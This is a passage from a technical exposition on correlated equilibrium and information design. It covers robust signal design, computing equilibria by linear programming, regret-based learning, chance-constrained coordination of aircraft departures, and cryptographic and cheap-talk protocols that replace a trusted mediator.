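so *p* must be below 11/19, or about 0.58. A cautious designer who uses only a public signal has to make investing worthwhile even for a firm that expects to invest alone, which requires *p* below 0.5. Private information can therefore do better than a public signal even though the firms' actions are complements. The earlier rule in favour of public signals holds only if the designer can count on the firms to choose the equilibrium she prefers.

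Privately telling both firms "invest" would not be enough, because each would know that the other had heard the same thing. Morris and colleagues add private numbers that work like the electronic mail game in reverse. Suppose *p* is 0.57. Whenever the government wants both firms to invest, it picks a starting number at random from a very long range, gives that number to one firm and the next number to the other, and flips a coin to decide which firm gets which. Occasionally, and only in a good market, it gives both firms the number 1. This is still much more likely than drawing 1 as the starting number.

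A firm that sees 1 is therefore almost certain that the market is good, so it invests. A firm that sees 2 thinks the other firm is about equally likely to have seen 1 or 3. It knows that a firm that sees 1 invests, and by the calculation above, that is just enough to make investing worthwhile. The same reasoning then applies to a firm that sees 3, and so on, so in the only equilibrium firms invest whatever number they see.

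This guarantee depends on a long chain of reasoning, because most firms would see a large number and each would have to trust that the other had worked through every step below it. The margin is also small, since the left side of the condition is only 0.0085 at *p* = 0.57. A public signal with *p* = 0.49 requires no such chain and gives up little investment, so it would often be the more sensible choice here.

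The loss from assuming the best equilibrium can be larger when agents differ. In Morris and colleagues' main example, one player has a slightly higher cost of investing than the other. A designer who could choose the equilibrium would get an average of 1.9 investors out of 2, by having the low-cost player invest every time. But the same plan also has an equilibrium in which nobody invests. If the designer instead assumes the worst equilibrium, the best plan gets an average of almost 1.5 investors, and either both players invest or neither does. Morris and colleagues show that such all-or-nothing plans are optimal in a wide class of games, as long as the players are not too different and the designer doesn't value the first few participants more than the last.

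For large groups of identical agents, the designer may not need specially constructed numbers. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that simple signals of the kind found in global games can achieve the best outcome possible under the worst equilibrium.

Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, apply sequential obedience to three people deciding whether to vaccinate. Vaccinating is worthwhile for a person acting alone in only one of the two states. A plan that satisfies only ordinary obedience recommends vaccination to everyone in both states and gives welfare of 9 if everyone follows it. But nobody vaccinating is also an equilibrium under that plan, with welfare of 0. Their own plan recommends vaccination every time in the favourable state and 68.4 per cent of the time in the other, which gives welfare of 8.05.

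For Morris and colleagues, the order is only a way to state the condition, whereas Farhadi and Chli treat it as a real series of private invitations. But under their plan, either all three people get an invitation or none do, so a person learns from the invitation alone exactly what they would learn from a public announcement. Farhadi and Chli calculate that someone who hears such an announcement and expects nobody else to vaccinate loses 0.167 by vaccinating. The bad equilibrium therefore remains unless the designer also sends something like the private numbers.

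If agents can change their actions over time, a designer may be able to rule out bad equilibria with public information alone. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, consider a designer who stays silent as long as players choose the action she prefers. If they start to lose faith in it, she releases public information that is inconclusive and affects their beliefs more strongly in one direction than the other. Under this policy, the only equilibrium is the one with the most participation. The name comes from put options, which protect an investor against a fall in price. The designer has no reason to abandon the policy when the time comes to act on it, so players don't have to rely on her promise.

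## Computing the signal and learning to follow it

Once a designer knows what a signal should achieve, she has to work out how often to send each set of recommendations. A computer can calculate this directly if the game is small and she knows the payoffs. Otherwise she may have to accept an equilibrium that isn't the best one, or let the agents find an equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly.

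### The linear program and its size

Let *z* stand for a combination of everyone's actions, *p*(*z*) for the probability that the mediator recommends it, and *V*(*z*) for the value the designer places on it, such as the total payoff. The best correlated equilibrium solves this linear program:

maximize Σ *p*(*z*) × *V*(*z*),

subject to the obedience inequalities, *p*(*z*) ≥ 0 for every *z*, and Σ *p*(*z*) = 1.

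With *n* agents and *m* actions each, there are *mⁿ* probabilities to choose and *nm*(*m* − 1) obedience inequalities.

| | 2 agents, 2 actions each | 10 agents, 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities to choose** | 4 | 9,765,625 |
| **Obedience inequalities** | 4 | 200 |
| **Terms in each inequality** | 2 | 1,953,125 |
| **Payoffs to specify** | 8 | 97,656,250 |

The program finds the best device for the two drivers in Chicken almost instantly. Ten agents already require heavy computation, and twenty agents with five actions each would require about 95 trillion probabilities.

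A linear program of this kind always has an optimum at a corner, where the number of probabilities above zero is at most the number of obedience inequalities plus one. For the ten agents, at least one optimal device therefore uses no more than 201 of the 9.8 million combinations, but it is hard to find out which ones.

### Games with a short description

Many large games can be described without a full table of payoffs. If ten agents with five actions each stand in a ring, and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and its two neighbours' actions, 125 numbers describe each agent's payoffs and 1,250 describe the game. In 2008, the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed how to find a correlated equilibrium of such games without listing every combination of actions.

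Their method builds on the contest between a mediator and a critic used to prove that a correlated equilibrium exists. Against any one critic, the mediator has an answer in which the agents' actions are independent and the critic wins nothing on average. The algorithm picks a critic, computes that answer, discards every critic the answer defeats, and repeats with one of the critics that remain. The ellipsoid method chooses each critic so that the remaining region shrinks quickly. After a manageable number of steps, no critic can beat all the answers, so there is some mixture of them against which no critic wins anything on average. That mixture is a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds its weights. To run the signal, the mediator picks one of the answers according to the weights and then draws each agent's action independently.

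The method works if a computer can quickly calculate average payoffs when agents randomize independently. In the ring, this means summing over 125 cases for each agent. But the algorithm stops at the first equilibrium it finds, which may be a poor one.

Finding the best equilibrium can be much harder than finding any equilibrium. Suppose that radio stations each choose one of two channels, and that for every pair of neighbouring stations there is a listener who gets 1 if the two choose different channels. The stations don't care which channel they use, so every plan satisfies obedience and finding a correlated equilibrium is trivial. But finding the one that pleases the most listeners means splitting the network of stations into two groups with as many links between them as possible. This problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which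 nobody has found one.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard for most families of games they studied. The two exceptions they found are games in which payoffs depend only on how many others choose each action, and games in which the network of who affects whom is close to a tree. A designer with many agents should therefore check whether her problem has one of these forms before settling for an arbitrary equilibrium.

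### Regret matching

Agents can also reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator or anyone computing anything for them. In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced a simple rule for repeated play called regret matching. After each round, an agent that has just played action *a* considers every alternative *b*. It adds up how much more it would have earned by playing *b* in all the past rounds where it played *a*, then divides by the total number of rounds. If this average regret is positive, the agent switches to *b* in the next round with a probability equal to the regret divided by a fixed number *μ*. With the remaining probability, it repeats *a*. *μ* must be large enough that the agent always has some chance of repeating its last action.

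The table shows two drivers playing Chicken repeatedly with *μ* = 4. The actions after the first round are one possible result of the random switches.

| Round | Row driver | Column driver | Row's regret, and chance of switching | Column's regret, and chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes | Goes | 2, so 1/2 | 2, so 1/2 |
| 2 | Yields | Goes | −1, so 0 | 1/2, so 1/8 |
| 3 | Yields | Yields | −1/3, so 0 | 1/3, so 1/12 |
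| 4 | Yields | Yields | 0, so 0 | 1/2, so 1/8 |

In round 1 the drivers crash and each gets 0, when yielding would have given 2. Row switches to yielding, while column keeps going. In round 2, column gets 7 by going, when yielding would have given him 6. Yielding in both rounds would have gained him 2 − 1 = 1 in total, or 1/2 per round. He has a 1 in 8 chance of switching to yielding, and he does switch. From then on he regrets not going, since row is yielding.

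Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every agent follows this rule, all the average regrets eventually fall to zero or below. If *p* is the share of past rounds in which each combination of actions occurred, an agent's average regret for not having played *b* instead of *a* is the left side of the obedience inequality with its sign reversed. So once no regret is positive, *p* is a correlated equilibrium. Switches are rare and the regrets change slowly, so an agent's play settles close to a distribution that the switches leave unchanged. The mediator used the same kind of distribution to keep the critic's payoff at zero.

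The drivers choose independently in each round, so the correlation comes from the history they share. Each driver needs to know only its own payoffs and what the others did. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, notes that independent players can therefore run such a process separately, and that "convergence" here refers to the distribution of play over all past rounds. The drivers may never settle on a fixed pattern, and the distribution can keep drifting among correlated equilibria. To build a working device, a designer can simulate the process, pick one of the simulated rounds at random, and privately recommend to each agent the action it took in that round.

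Regret matching can keep agents in a poor equilibrium. Suppose two players in a stag hunt both start by hunting hares. Each gets 0 and would have got −2 by waiting for the stag alone, so neither has any regret and both hunt hares forever. The frequencies of their actions are a correlated equilibrium from the first round. Agents who learn this way may still need a signal to move them to a better one.

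### Swap regret

Swap regret is how much an agent would have gained by replacing each action it took with the best fixed substitute for that action. External regret allows only one substitute for all of the agent's actions. If every agent's external regret per round falls to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and if every agent's swap regret per round falls to zero, they approach the set of correlated equilibria.

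The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to build a learner with low swap regret from learners with low external regret. The agent runs one ordinary learner for each of its actions, and each learner outputs how often to replace its action with each of the others. The agent then draws its action from a distribution that these replacements leave unchanged. Each learner covers the rounds in which its action is played, and because its external regret is low, no fixed substitute would have done much better in those rounds.

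If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are *N* actions, reducing external regret to *ε* per round takes about log *N*/*ε*² rounds, while Blum and Mansour's method takes about *N* times as many. With 1,000 actions and *ε* = 0.2, that is roughly 170 rounds compared with 170,000, ignoring constant factors.

*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) removed most of this dependence on the number of actions. Its method runs ordinary learners at *d* different speeds and follows one of them at random in each round. A slow learner keeps its advice fixed for a long block of rounds. Within that block, a faster learner starts afresh and soon earns nearly as much as the best fixed action for the block. So when the agent follows the faster learner, it already gets nearly all it could have gained by replacing the slow learner's advice. The fastest learner has no faster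 one to offset its regret, which adds at most 1/*d* to the total. If an ordinary learner reaches external regret *ε* in *M* rounds, the combined learner reaches swap regret *ε* + 1/*d* in *M*ᵈ rounds.

For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of rounds now grows only as a power of log *N*. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) independently reached a similar result in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. This slower growth matters most when an agent has an enormous number of plans, as in a game with many successive decisions. An agent facing 200 yes-or-no decisions has about 10⁶⁰ plans, but log *N* is only 139.

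The improvement is less useful in practice than it sounds, because the number of rounds is exponential in 1/*ε*. To guarantee swap regret of 0.2 with 1,000 actions, the new method could use *ε* = 0.1 and *d* = 10, which requires about 691¹⁰ rounds, or more than 10²⁸. The old method needs far fewer. Dagan and colleagues also prove that any method needs a number of rounds that is either close to *N*/*ε*² or exponential in some power of 1/*ε*.

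Low swap regret also gives only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than *ε* on average by disobeying. That average covers all of an agent's recommendations, so it can be small even when the agent would gain a lot by disobeying a rare one. If an agent hears a recommendation 1 per cent of the time and would gain 5 by disobeying it, this adds only 0.05 to the average. A designer who computes a signal by learning should therefore check the gain from disobeying each recommendation separately, especially if a rare one concerns a dangerous situation.

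### Learning with private information

When agents have types, low swap regret is not enough for a communication equilibrium, because an agent could also gain by lying about its type. Fujii defines untruthful swap regret to cover this case. In each round, chance draws new types and each agent picks a strategy, which gives an action for every type it might have. An agent can deviate by looking up, whenever it has a certain type, the action its strategy gives to some other type, and then playing a fixed substitute for that action. Its regret is how much it would have gained in past rounds from the best such deviation. In the earlier game with a partner and a rival, these deviations include the double deviation in which a rival claims to be a partner and then calls the opposite side.

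Fujii proves that if every agent keeps this regret low, the distribution of play converges to a communication equilibrium. He also gives an efficient algorithm for keeping the regret low, and shows that no algorithm can reduce it faster by more than a constant factor. A designer can therefore simulate the agents, record how they play for each combination of types, and give the resulting plan to a mediator.

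This process can't find every communication equilibrium. The learners choose their strategies without seeing one another's types, so manuals drawn up in advance could always produce the same result. In the earlier game where the right actions depend on whether two players' types match, learners will therefore succeed at most half the time.

Fujii's 2023 paper also shows that most known guarantees about the welfare of ordinary equilibria carry over to the outcomes of this learning process when types are independent. These guarantees rest on a property called smoothness. An agent with no regret earns at least as much as it would have by switching to its part in the best possible outcome. In a smooth game, adding up these comparisons across agents sets a minimum for total welfare.

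The bounds given earlier also limit what learning can achieve in the games that Fujii studied in 2025. With independent types, learning reaches at least half of the best possible welfare, but it cannot exceed 63 per cent in games where manuals cannot. When types are correlated, the guarantee for the worst equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of agents *n* grows, whether the mediator asks for the types or already knows them, so learning guarantees very little when there are many agents.

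### Games played in stages

In a game with several stages, a mediator could give each agent a complete plan at the start, but an agent who knows its whole plan may exploit what the plan reveals about the others. In 2008, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges defined an alternative called extensive-form correlated equilibrium. The mediator still draws a complete plan for everyone before play begins, but it reveals each recommendation only when the agent reaches that decision. An agent who disobeys receives no further recommendations. This arrangement is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying at any point and then playing as it likes.

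In Myerson's two-stage game, an extensive-form correlated equilibrium can reproduce the coin toss between the stages, because the mediator at first tells player 1 only to go in.

Zhang and Sandholm compare how hard these equilibria are to compute. An algorithm can find one extensive-form correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but finding the best one is NP-hard. When they wrote, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could find even one exact equilibrium of the type in which agents see their whole plan at the start. Dagan and colleagues later showed how to find an approximate one in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy.

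Surprisingly, the best equilibrium is easier to find when the mediator can also receive messages from the agents, remember them and use them in later recommendations. Zhang and Sandholm find the best communication equilibrium in polynomial time by treating the mediator as an additional player with perfect memory. A short list of linear constraints can describe every strategy of such a player, so the problem becomes a linear program of moderate size. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator acts like a player who forgets what it has learned about one agent before it advises another, and no such short list is known for players who forget.

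Their program also stays small because it follows only one disobedient agent at a time, which is all an equilibrium condition requires. If agents can't lie but may stay silent, the program is almost as small as the game tree. Zhang and Sandholm argue that many proposed applications of correlated equilibrium, such as ridesharing, should use a mediator that listens, because the equilibrium is easier to compute and a real coordinator would remember what it heard anyway. But their bound on computing time grows with the size of the tree. Ten agents who each choose simultaneously among five actions already produce a tree with 9.8 million endings, so their result doesn't solve the problem of large numbers of agents.

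### When the designer has the payoffs wrong

The best device in Chicken can fail if the payoffs are even slightly wrong, and so can the solution to any such linear program. One remedy is to require a margin. In *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria*, Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026) assume that the designer misjudges each agent's gain from disobeying by a random amount. They define a chance-constrained correlated equilibrium, in which every recommendation must remain worth following with at least a chosen probability. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, an agent must expect to lose at least *kσ* by disobeying, where *k* is 1.28 for 90 per cent confidence and 2.33 for 99 per cent. The inequalities remain linear, so a linear program can still find the best device.

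In Chicken, suppose that *σ* is 0.3. The table shows the best device at each level of confidence.

| Confidence | Required loss from disobeying | Both drivers yield | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 5.25 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 5.05 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.28 | 4.92 |

The designer gives up 0.2 per driver for 90 per cent confidence, which seems well worth it if a driver who disobeys might cause a crash. That confidence applies to each agent separately, so if six agents each had only the minimum margin and their errors were independent, all six would follow the device only 53 per cent of the time.

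Im and colleagues apply the method to simulated airport departures. In a virtual queue, aircraft wait at the gate instead of on the taxiway. A coordinator decides how many may leave, while each airline decides which of its own aircraft to send. The coordinator wants to minimize total delay, but the airlines care more about their larger aircraft. Every four minutes, the coordinator recommends to each airline which aircraft to release. The simulated airport has two runways, and each can handle two departures in that time.

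Over a simulated hour, recommendations reduced accumulated delay by 6.0 to 8.9 per cent compared with the current practice of first come, first served. The reduction was larger when the coordinator knew the airlines' costs exactly. In separate tests of single four-minute periods, with 100 trials for each setting, at least one airline disobeyed in 10 to 20 per cent of trials when the coordinator ignored its uncertainty. Airlines almost never disobeyed under one of the two methods that allowed for the uncertainty. But when the errors were very large, ignoring the uncertainty sometimes led to less delay over the hour, because the coordinator could then choose from more plans. The hour-long test used only one flight schedule, and no real airline has yet shown that it would follow such advice.

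The full linear program took longer than the four minutes available once nine aircraft were waiting. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a faster method that handled 14 aircraft within that limit. It searches only for non-randomized Nash equilibria that satisfy the margin, then chooses the mixture of them with the least delay.

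Their case for the shortcut is weaker than it looks. Nine aircraft give only 512 combinations, and ordinary software solves linear programs of that size in well under a second, so the slow computation probably comes from the general-purpose solver they used. The faster method also checked every combination in these tests, so it would eventually slow down too as the number of combinations grows. The aircraft delay from a mixture of equilibria is an average of their delays, so no mixture can beat the best single equilibrium in it. The method therefore amounts to finding the best Nash equilibrium and announcing it, which is useful but gives up the extra gains from private recommendations. In Chicken, it would give the drivers a total of 9 instead of 10.5.

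A designer who can study the agents before running the signal must decide what to measure first. In *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026) recommend multiplying two numbers for each obedience inequality: the designer's uncertainty about the agent's gain from disobeying, and the inequality's shadow price, which is how much the best outcome would improve if the inequality were slightly looser. In Chicken, only the "yield" inequalities limit the best device, so a designer should find out how much a driver would gain by ignoring "yield" and needn't worry much about "go".

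They tested this in a simulation where four queues of aircraft compete for two landing sites, which gives 256 combinations of actions. Removing the uncertainty from the five inequalities with the highest products lowered the expected cost more than choosing five by shadow price alone or at random. Correlated recommendations reduced the median cost by 28 to 41 per cent compared with a randomly chosen Nash equilibrium. Part of this reduction comes from having someone choose among the equilibria.

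Requiring more confidence didn't always help in this simulation. When collisions between plans did a lot of harm, raising the required confidence from 75 to 99 per cent steadily made things worse. When they did little harm, a middle level was best. The simulation also made the designer's errors larger when collisions were more harmful, and larger errors rule out more of the good plans. This may explain why raising the required confidence made things worse in those cases, even though disobedience does more damage there. The results are a reason to test several levels of confidence, but they don't give a general rule for choosing one.

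### Training learners to use a signal

Regret matching produces correlation without a signal, but learning agents may not learn to use a signal that a designer provides. In *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, a student paper from the University of Warwick, Sampat (2026) trained pairs of neural networks on a stream of new two-player, two-action games. Each network saw the payoffs and a private recommendation. Training reduced each network's external regret, the amount it could have gained from the best single action given how the other network played.

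The networks learned to ignore the recommendation. Sampat tried making the recommendation a larger share of the input, and also tried designs in which a network couldn't process the payoffs without processing the recommendation too, but none of the trained pairs followed it in either case. Training networks first on games where following the recommendation earned especially high payoffs raised the success rate to 43 per cent.

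This failure is consistent with theory. Two agents who ignore the signal and play a Nash equilibrium have no external or swap regret, so minimising either gives them no reason to use the signal. Sampat therefore trained the networks on what she calls obedience regret, which measures how much an agent could gain by departing from the recommended action, given how the other agent responds to its own recommendation. In tests on games the networks had not seen, both networks followed the signal in 79 per cent of games on average. The rate varied between 68 and 90 per cent over 100 tests during training.

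The positive result calls for more caution than the negative one. The formula printed in the paper compares the recommended action with its alternatives but leaves out what the network does, so minimizing it would not directly train a network to follow the signal. The code may have used a different formula. The regret also fell to zero almost at once, while about a fifth of the test games still failed. For each game, the signal was the combination of actions with the highest total payoff, which a network could work out from the payoffs alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether networks can learn to follow a device like the one in Chicken, where the recommendations vary at random and each agent must act without knowing the other's recommendation.

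In Sampat's other experiment, the learners had no signal. She first trained networks only on stag hunts in which hunting the stag was clearly better for both players, and they chose the stag in 99.5 per cent of test games. But after she started training them on random games of all kinds, that share soon fell to zero. If this holds more generally, a designer can't count on early training to keep agents at a good equilibrium once they start learning from other situations.

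## Running the signal without a trusted mediator

Agents who are willing to follow a signal must still believe that it comes from the plan they agreed to. A mediator can rig the draw. In Chicken, a mediator who secretly favoured the row driver could tell the column driver to yield every time. The column driver would be slow to notice, because even an honest mediator using the best device would tell him to yield ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. A mediator can also leak recommendations, and agents would disobey some of them if they knew what the others had been told. A mediator who collects agents' types, as in a communication equilibrium, can pass them on to rivals.

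How much trust the agents need depends on the signal. For a public signal, only the draw has to be honest. If the signal consists of private recommendations, those recommendations and any reports the agents make also have to stay secret. Some agents already have a mediator they trust with all of this, perhaps a regulator, but the rest need a substitute.

### Commit and reveal

For a public signal, agents can use any random event that all of them can see and none can influence, such as a lottery draw. Otherwise, they can produce a random number themselves. Suppose two people each announce 0 or 1 and use the sum to decide between a concert and a match. Whoever speaks second controls the result, which speaking at exactly the same moment would prevent. Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013), in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*, find that what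 agents can draw jointly without relying on codes that are hard to break depends on whether they speak simultaneously or in turn.

Agents who have to speak in turn can get much the same effect by committing to their numbers first. The computer scientist Manuel Blum described a version for two people on the telephone in the early 1980s. With *N* possible signals, the steps are:

1. Each agent privately picks a random whole number from 0 to *N* − 1.
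2. Each agent publishes a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. A common way to make one is to feed the agent's name, the number and a long random string into a cryptographic hash function. This is a program that turns any input into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code or find a second input that gives the same one.
3. Once all the commitments have arrived, each agent reveals its number and string, and the others recompute the code to check them.
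4. The agents add up the numbers and divide by *N*. The remainder is the signal.

If even one agent picks at random, every remainder is equally likely, because the others fixed their numbers without knowing that agent's number. Without the random string, an agent could work out another's number by computing the code for each possible number and seeing which one matched. The name stops Bob from submitting Ann's commitment as his own and then repeating what she revealed. If he could do that, their two numbers would always be equal, and with *N* = 2 the signal would always be 0.

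The last agent to reveal still has an advantage, because it can work out the signal first and refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. Lepinski, Micali and colleagues (2004), in *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, cite Richard Cleve's proof that no exchange of messages can fully prevent this sort of advantage unless most of the agents are honest. But the agents can often ensure that refusing gains nothing. In the battle of the sexes, the couple can agree that anyone who refuses to reveal loses the toss, so both go to the other person's event. They will keep to this agreement because both going to that event is an equilibrium. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, show that Blum's coin toss can coordinate two agents without empty threats, which are threats an agent would not want to carry out.

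### A mediator who speaks only in public

Private recommendations are harder to replace, but agents can trust the mediator with less. In *One Shot Public Mediated Talk*, Lehrer and Sorin (1997) consider a mediator who receives a private message from each agent and uses a fixed rule to turn the messages into one public announcement. Each agent then acts on the announcement and its own message.

Such a mediator can run the equal-thirds device in Chicken. Each driver picks 0, 1 or 2 at random and privately sends it to the mediator. If the numbers differ, the mediator announces the row driver's number. If they match, it announces the number before theirs, counting 2 as the number before 0. The row driver yields if she hears her own number and otherwise goes. The column driver yields if he hears the number before his own and otherwise goes.

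| | Column sends 0 | Column sends 1 | Column sends 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row sends 0** | "2": row goes | "0": both yield | "0": column goes |
| **Row sends 1** | "1": column goes | "0": row goes | "1": both yield |
| **Row sends 2** | "2": both yield | "2": column goes | "1": row goes |

Each outcome appears once in every row and every column, so neither driver can change the odds by choosing a particular number. A row driver who sent 0 and hears "0" knows that the other driver sent 1 or 2, and considers him equally likely to yield or go, as the device requires. The mediator makes no random draws, and the drivers can check its announcement afterwards by comparing numbers. They still have to trust it to keep their numbers secret until they have acted.

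### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Agents might also do without a mediator by talking to each other before they act. Economists call this cheap talk, because messages don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. Coordinating this way is hardest with two agents, because both hear every message. Once they stop talking, anything else that affects one agent's choice, such as a private coin toss, is independent of what affects the other's. Each must then choose a best reply to the other's independent choice, so every conversation ends in a Nash equilibrium. Talk between two agents is therefore no better than a public signal, and it can't raise the total payoff in Chicken above 28/3.

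With more agents, some can know things that others don't. In 1992, Imre Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* that four or more agents can replace the mediator when everyone knows the payoffs. Two agents can also play without a mediator if two others help them communicate. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) sets out a version of his protocol. The agents start with a list of equally likely outcomes. Agent 1 picks a random shuffle of the list and tells agent 3, while agent 2 picks a random position and tells agent 4. The outcome is whatever the shuffle puts in that position. Nobody knows both the shuffle and the position, so nobody knows the outcome or can steer it alone. The agents then exchange scrambled versions of this information, from which each can work out only its own action.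 Two agents send each of these scrambled messages, so the recipient notices if either lies.

Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in 1998 that three agents can replace a mediator when payoffs are known. According to *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025), his result lets them come as close as they like to any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers and which gives each agent a higher payoff than its worst Nash equilibrium does. For agents with private information, Françoise Forges showed in 1990 that four can replace the mediator. Her result and Bárány's may rely on empty threats, which Dino Gerardi ruled out in 2004 for five or more agents. Ben-Porath claimed in 2003 that three agents were enough if they could punish a cheat, but his proof contained a serious error, and the corrected version needs four.

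*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) reduces the number of agents needed from Gerardi's five to four. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into shares that individually reveal nothing about it. Suppose an agent's secret is 4. It picks a random number, say 3, and gives agent *i* the remainder of 4 + 3*i* on division by 11. The four agents' shares are then 7, 10, 2 and 5. One share is compatible with every possible secret, but any two determine the line the shares lie on, and therefore the secret.

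The agents share their types and some random numbers in this way. They then do the mediator's calculation on the shares instead of the numbers, and send each agent the shares of its own recommendation. An agent accepts a recommendation once three shares lie on one line. At most one of the three can be false, and the two honest ones determine the correct line. To withstand *k* dishonest agents, an agent needs 2*k* + 1 agreeing shares, which must arrive even if *k* agents send nothing, so the number of agents *n* must be greater than 3*k*. If messages can arrive arbitrarily late, nobody can tell a silent agent from a slow one, and *n* must be greater than 4*k*.

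The 2023 proof also has to show that agents who notice cheating will still follow the protocol. It assumes they believe that the cheats sent wrong messages only to them, and that everyone else will therefore finish the calculation correctly. This belief is consistent with the equilibrium, but real agents who saw a protocol going wrong might well believe something else. The protocol of Laclau and colleagues also needs only four agents, but it handles cheating by running eleven versions of the conversation at once. In six of them, a particular pair of agents never talk to each other directly, and in another four, one agent says nothing. If someone spoils the main version, the agents can switch to one that the cheat could not affect.

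Most of these protocols draw from a list of equally likely outcomes, so they can produce only rational probabilities. Wang shows how five agents can produce any probability, including irrational ones such as √2/2, but they have to exchange numbers of unlimited precision. A designer will rarely need irrational probabilities, because when the payoffs are rational, the linear program for the best device always has a solution with rational probabilities.

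### A cryptographic protocol for two agents

The argument that two agents can't replace the mediator depends on each agent understanding everything it has heard. With encryption, both agents can see a message that only one of them can read. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), use this to show that two agents with limited computing power can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium.

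To run the best device in Chicken, the drivers write down a list of four pairs of recommendations. Two of the pairs tell both drivers to yield, one tells only the row driver to go, and one tells only the column driver to go. The row driver has an encryption key whose public half the column driver knows. They then proceed as follows:

1. The row driver shuffles the list, encrypts both halves of every pair separately, and sends the column driver the result. She also gives him a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces him that these are the agreed pairs without revealing their order.
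2. The column driver picks one pair at random and takes the half meant for her. The encryption lets him change how this message looks without changing its content or being able to read it. He sends her the disguised version, with a proof that it came from her list.
3. She decrypts it and learns her recommendation, but she can't tell which pair it came from. She then sends him the unencrypted halves meant for him from all four pairs, in the shuffled order, along with the random numbers she used to encrypt them.
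4. He encrypts the half from his chosen pair again, checks that it matches what she first sent, and reads his recommendation.

Three of the halves he sees in the last step are "yield". If his is one of these, he can't tell which of the three pairs it came from. Her half is "yield" in two of those pairs and "go" in the third, so he thinks she will yield with probability 2/3, just as he would with a mediator. If the steps are combined efficiently, the drivers exchange only five messages.

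The drivers must be able to talk before they act, and must then act simultaneously. Neither can have more than a negligible chance of breaking the encryption. Each must also respond if the other cheats or stops early, because an agent caught cheating still chooses an action. In the protocol by Dodis and colleagues, the other agent holds the cheat to the lowest payoff it can force. In Chicken, this means going, which leaves the cheat with at most 2. A driver who obeys expects 14/3 after hearing "yield" and 7 after hearing "go", so neither gains by stopping early. Dodis and colleagues prove that in any game, an agent expects at least as much from following a correlated equilibrium's recommendation as from being punished.

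This threat is believable in Chicken, because the punisher gets 7 if the cheat yields. In other games, punishing might hurt the punisher too, so a cheat could doubt the threat. Dodis and colleagues say that their result extends to equilibria without empty threats in most games of interest. Gradwohl and colleagues argue that the usual test for such threats doesn't suit cryptography. That test requires an agent's strategy to be the best one after every possible message, but for any encrypted message, some program already contains the answer. They propose a weaker test and design a protocol that passes it. The protocol works only for mixtures of Nash equilibria that no other such mixture improves on for both agents, and a public coin can already produce those. A designer who wants the extra gains from private recommendations should therefore check whether the punishment is believable in their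 game.

A lost connection could do more damage than a driver who cheats. Each driver might conclude that the other had stopped communicating on purpose, and if both went ahead as punishment, they would crash.

### Entangled particles and the CHSH game

If the right actions depend on private types, agents without a mediator have to exchange information after they learn those types. If they can't, or don't want to reveal anything, they can still share random numbers beforehand. The CHSH game from physics, named after four physicists, shows how little this can achieve. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2017) uses the game to connect physics with game theory.

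Two agents each have type 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and each chooses action 0 or 1. Both win if their actions match, unless both types are 1, in which case both win if their actions differ. If both always choose 0, they win 75 per cent of the time.

No plan agreed in advance wins more than 75 per cent of the time. For the agents to win in all four cases, agent 1's action as type 0 would have to match agent 2's action as either type, so agent 2 would have to take the same action as both types. But agent 1's action as type 1 would have to match one of agent 2's actions and differ from the other, which is impossible if they are the same. Any plan without randomness therefore loses in at least one case. Sharing a coin doesn't help, because each result selects one of these plans, and the average of their win rates can't exceed 75 per cent.

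The same reasoning applies whenever all agents have the same payoff. A shared coin that carries no information about the types or the state only averages over plans, so the best plan without the coin does at least as well. The coin can still help agents settle on one of several equally good plans, or keep an opponent from predicting what they will do.

A mediator that knew both types could make the agents win every time. It would toss a coin, tell agent 1 to play the result, and tell agent 2 to play the opposite if both types were 1 and the same otherwise. Each agent would hear 0 or 1 equally often whatever the other's type, so neither would learn the other's type from the advice. Auletta and colleagues call such advice belief-invariant. Competing companies could use an equilibrium based on it to coordinate without revealing trade secrets to each other, though they would still have to reveal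 them to the mediator.

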